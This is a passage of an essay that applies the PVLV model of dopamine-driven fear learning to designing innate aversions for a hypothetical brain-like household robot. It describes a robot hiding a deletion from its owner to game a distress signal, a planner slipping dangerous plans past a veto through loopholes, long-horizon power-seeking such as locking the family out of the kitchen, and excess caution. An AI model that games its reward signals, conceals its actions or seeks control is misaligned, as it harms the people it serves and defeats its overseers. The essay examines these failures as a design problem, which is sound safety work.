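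Relief is also weaker than disappointment. A missing reward causes a strong pause in dopamine firing, while a missing shock causes only a small burst, and Mollick and colleagues did not know whether that burst was large enough to teach avoidance. The burst does seem to matter for extinction, the fading of a learned fear. Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning by signaling the omission of expected aversive outcomes*, found that dopamine neurons in mice responded to the missing harm early in extinction, and that stronger responses went with better extinction. Luo, Uematsu and colleagues (2018), in *A dopaminergic switch for fear to safety transitions*, found that fear did not extinguish properly without this activity. These experiments studied only how fear fades, so they don't show whether relief is strong enough to teach an animal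 what to do.

In the PVLV model, extinction adds new learning and leaves the old association largely intact. Suppose a rat has learned in one room that a tone predicts a shock, with a strength of 1. The experimenter then plays the tone without shocks in a second room until the evidence against a shock reaches 0.9, which leaves a net expectation of 0.1. Only the cells that represent evidence against the shock receive information about the room, so they are inactive back in the first room and the expectation returns to 1. Learned responses return in the same way in real animals, which psychologists call renewal.

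PVLV is a model of Pavlovian learning, and none of its 12 simulations includes an animal choosing how to avoid a shock. Mollick and colleagues list avoidance among their open questions, partly because freezing can interfere with it. The model also contains some dopamine neurons that fire in response to harm, but nothing in it learns from them. It can therefore give designers ideas, but it provides no evidence that a robot with these pathways would be safer.

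### Where Byrnes disagrees

Byrnes's main objection is that PVLV trains everything with one dopamine signal. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, he proposes several simultaneous signals. One trains behaviour on ordinary rewards, some train particular subsystems on narrower rewards, and others teach circuits in the amygdala when to produce a response such as a flinch. A flinch circuit should learn whether flinching was appropriate, which it can be even when things go badly.

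Byrnes also thinks that PVLV connects predictions too directly to good and bad. An animal may salivate when it expects salt, but the salt is good for it if it lacks salt and bad if it has just eaten too much. He would therefore put the hypothalamus and brainstem between the prediction and the dopamine signal, so that the signal can depend on the body's needs. Mollick has told him that information about those needs can reach the ventral striatum by another route in PVLV, but Byrnes suspects that the learning would still go wrong.

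They also disagree about how signals from the amygdala reach the habenula, since no direct connection is known. Mollick and colleagues route signals about bad outcomes through the ventral striatum, while Byrnes thinks the amygdala's signals pass through the hypothalamus and brainstem. No experiment described here decides between them, but the point about salt is useful to a designer whichever account is right. For example, a robot that predicts breaking glass should treat it as bad in someone's kitchen but as part of the job at a recycling plant.

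### Which harms can a designer build in?

Suppose a company wants a brain-like household robot to have an innate aversion to damaging people's property. Nobody has built such a robot, so the claims below about its behaviour are conjecture, even where they draw on experiments on animals.

The designer can detect some damage with simple signals, such as the sound of breaking glass or a sudden force on the robot's arm. These signals work from the first day, but they don't reliably indicate damage to property. Emptying bottles into a recycling bin triggers them, but deleting the family's photographs does not. To tell these cases apart, the robot needs concepts of ownership, value and permission, all of which it has to learn.

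A Thought Assessor could extend the simple signal by learning, after a few accidents, to predict a crash when the robot considers carrying a vase across a wet floor. But it would still predict only crashes, so it wouldn't protect the photographs. The designer could add a second signal that responds when a person sounds upset. The robot might then learn that deleting photographs is bad, or it might learn to hide the deletion from the owner. Hiding it would be a way of gaming the signal, like falling without setting off the sensor.

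A robot might be able to learn the concept of ownership in stages. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model of infant vision that starts with a simple cue, one object making another move. The model uses this cue to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands to learn where people are looking. A robot might similarly start by noticing who carries, uses and puts away each object. But the model concerned vision, and nobody has shown that the method works for a social rule like ownership.

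Another option is to let the robot learn first, then find its concept of ownership and attach the aversion to that. Byrnes warns against relying on this because the robot's model of the world might have millions of unlabelled entries, which would keep changing as it learned. A company that repeatedly paused its robot to inspect them could also lose business to a less careful competitor.

### Reward, reflex or veto?

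An aversion can lower the robot's reward, trigger a fixed response or rule out a plan. The table compares these three effects for two decisions. In the first, a short cut past a vase saves time worth 2 points but has a 3% chance of breaking the vase. In the second, reaching an injured person is worth 1,000 points, but the robot has to break a door to do it.

| Form of aversion | Short cut past the vase | Locked door |
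|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 for damage | Takes it, because the expected penalty is only 1.5 | Breaks the door |
| Reflex that stops the arm on hard contact | Stops when it hits the vase, perhaps too late | Stops at the first push |
| Veto on plans with more than a 1% chance of damage | Goes the long way round | Leaves the door shut |

A penalty allows exceptions, but it also allows the robot to risk breaking the vase. A reflex needs no learning, which makes it useful where even one mistake would be unacceptable. For the robot, a reflex is better suited to preventing a crushing force on someone's hand than to preventing property damage, which often involves no contact at all.

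The veto is the strictest of the three, but it depends on the learned predictor. If the predictor wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 1,000 and the planner considers 10,000 dangerous plans, about ten will get through, and the planner may choose them because they are quick. Byrnes argues that there is no principled line between a clever solution and a loophole, so a planner that can find one can also find the other. Relying on the veto alone would therefore be risky.

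A designer who uses one should also give a person the power to override it, or the injured person stays behind the door.

### Should the aversion weaken with safe experience?

The robot needs a fixed aversion to breakage and a changeable aversion to whatever it expects to lead to breakage. Suppose it breaks a glass in its first week and comes to expect damage in kitchens, with a strength of 0.8. If it then stays out of kitchens, it gets no chance to learn otherwise, like an animal that keeps avoiding a shock that no longer comes.

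Supervised practice could correct this, and the designer has to decide what the practice changes. If it erases the old expectation, the robot loses its caution in every kitchen, including one with crystal on the edge of a shelf. If it works as extinction does in PVLV, practice in one family's kitchen might build up evidence of 0.7 against damage, lowering the robot's expectation there from 0.8 to 0.1. In every new home the expectation would start at 0.8 again, so the robot would be too cautious at first and the company would have to pay for more practice.

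That caution is easier to justify for irreversible harm. The robot could lose its fear of scuffing a doormat everywhere, but still fear deleting photographs on each new computer. The designer could also make caution rise with uncertainty, as in the flexible fear model that Mahajan and colleagues tested in small mazes.

In PVLV, expecting a harm does not fully cancel the error signal it produces, which suggests a further safeguard. The robot would still receive a small error signal each time it broke something, even if it had expected to, so it would keep looking for a gentler method. At the recycling plant, where its job is to break things, the same signal would push it to stop working.

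### Should the drive have a limit?

Many biological drives are homeostatic, meaning they keep something within a healthy range. Hunger, for example, fades after a meal. Asterisk describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory that identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that regulate social contact in a similar way. Isolation produces an unpleasant state that makes mice seek each other out, and they interact more when they meet again.

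An unlimited aversion to property damage could make the robot lock the family out of their own kitchen, because people break plates too. A homeostatic version would penalise only the risk above a tolerated level:

penalty = w × max(0, predicted damage − tolerance)

If the tolerance is one broken item a year, reducing the expected number from three to one improves the robot's score, but reducing it from one to zero doesn't. The aversion should also count only damage that the robot causes, or items the family breaks could push the total over the limit.

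If the designer caps the total penalty at 50 points a day and breaking a vase incurs a 50-point penalty, a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to be careful for the rest of the day. The tolerance should therefore limit how much safety the robot seeks, without limiting the penalty for further damage.

Even a well-chosen tolerance may not stop a capable planner from seeking control. Byrnes argues that agents with preferences about the distant future tend to seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. A robot trying to make sure it stays within its tolerance for the next ten years could still have a reason to lock the kitchen. No one has tested whether homeostatic drives would reduce this problem in a brain-like AGI.

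### A planner that avoids unwelcome thoughts

A robot that plans has to imagine damage to prevent it. In Byrnes's theory, one Thought Assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is, so the thought of damage could itself become unpleasant. PVLV offers a possible mechanism, because its learned value system attaches value to whatever comes before an outcome. If a thought can act as a cue, the robot could learn to avoid thinking about damage as well as the damage itself.

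Suppose a shelf of glasses may be loose. If the robot does nothing, there is a 10% chance of a collapse with a penalty of 50, an expected loss of 5. Checking the shelf carries a penalty of 0.5 and prevents the collapse, so the robot should check. But if its assessor gives −8 to any thought that involves shattering glass, thinking about the shelf scores −8 and thinking about the laundry scores 0. The planner then turns to the laundry before it has compared checking the shelf with doing nothing, much as a person might avoid opening a letter from the bank.

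This failure would be hard to notice, because the robot would seem calm and might have no accidents for months. It could also persist for the same reason as the fear of kitchens.

One remedy is to score a plan by how much it reduces the expected damage. Checking the shelf would then score 4.5 points, even if the thought of a collapse is unpleasant. Another is a built-in response that keeps the planner's attention on a predicted accident until the planner has compared some ways to prevent it. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces, so this way of steering attention may have a biological precedent.

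A designer could test for thought avoidance in a simulator by loosening some shelves and giving the robot clear signs that they are loose. The designer would then compare how often the planner considers a collapse in two copies of the robot, one with the aversion and one without. If the copy with the aversion considers a collapse less often and leaves more shelves unchecked, the aversion is making the robot less safe.
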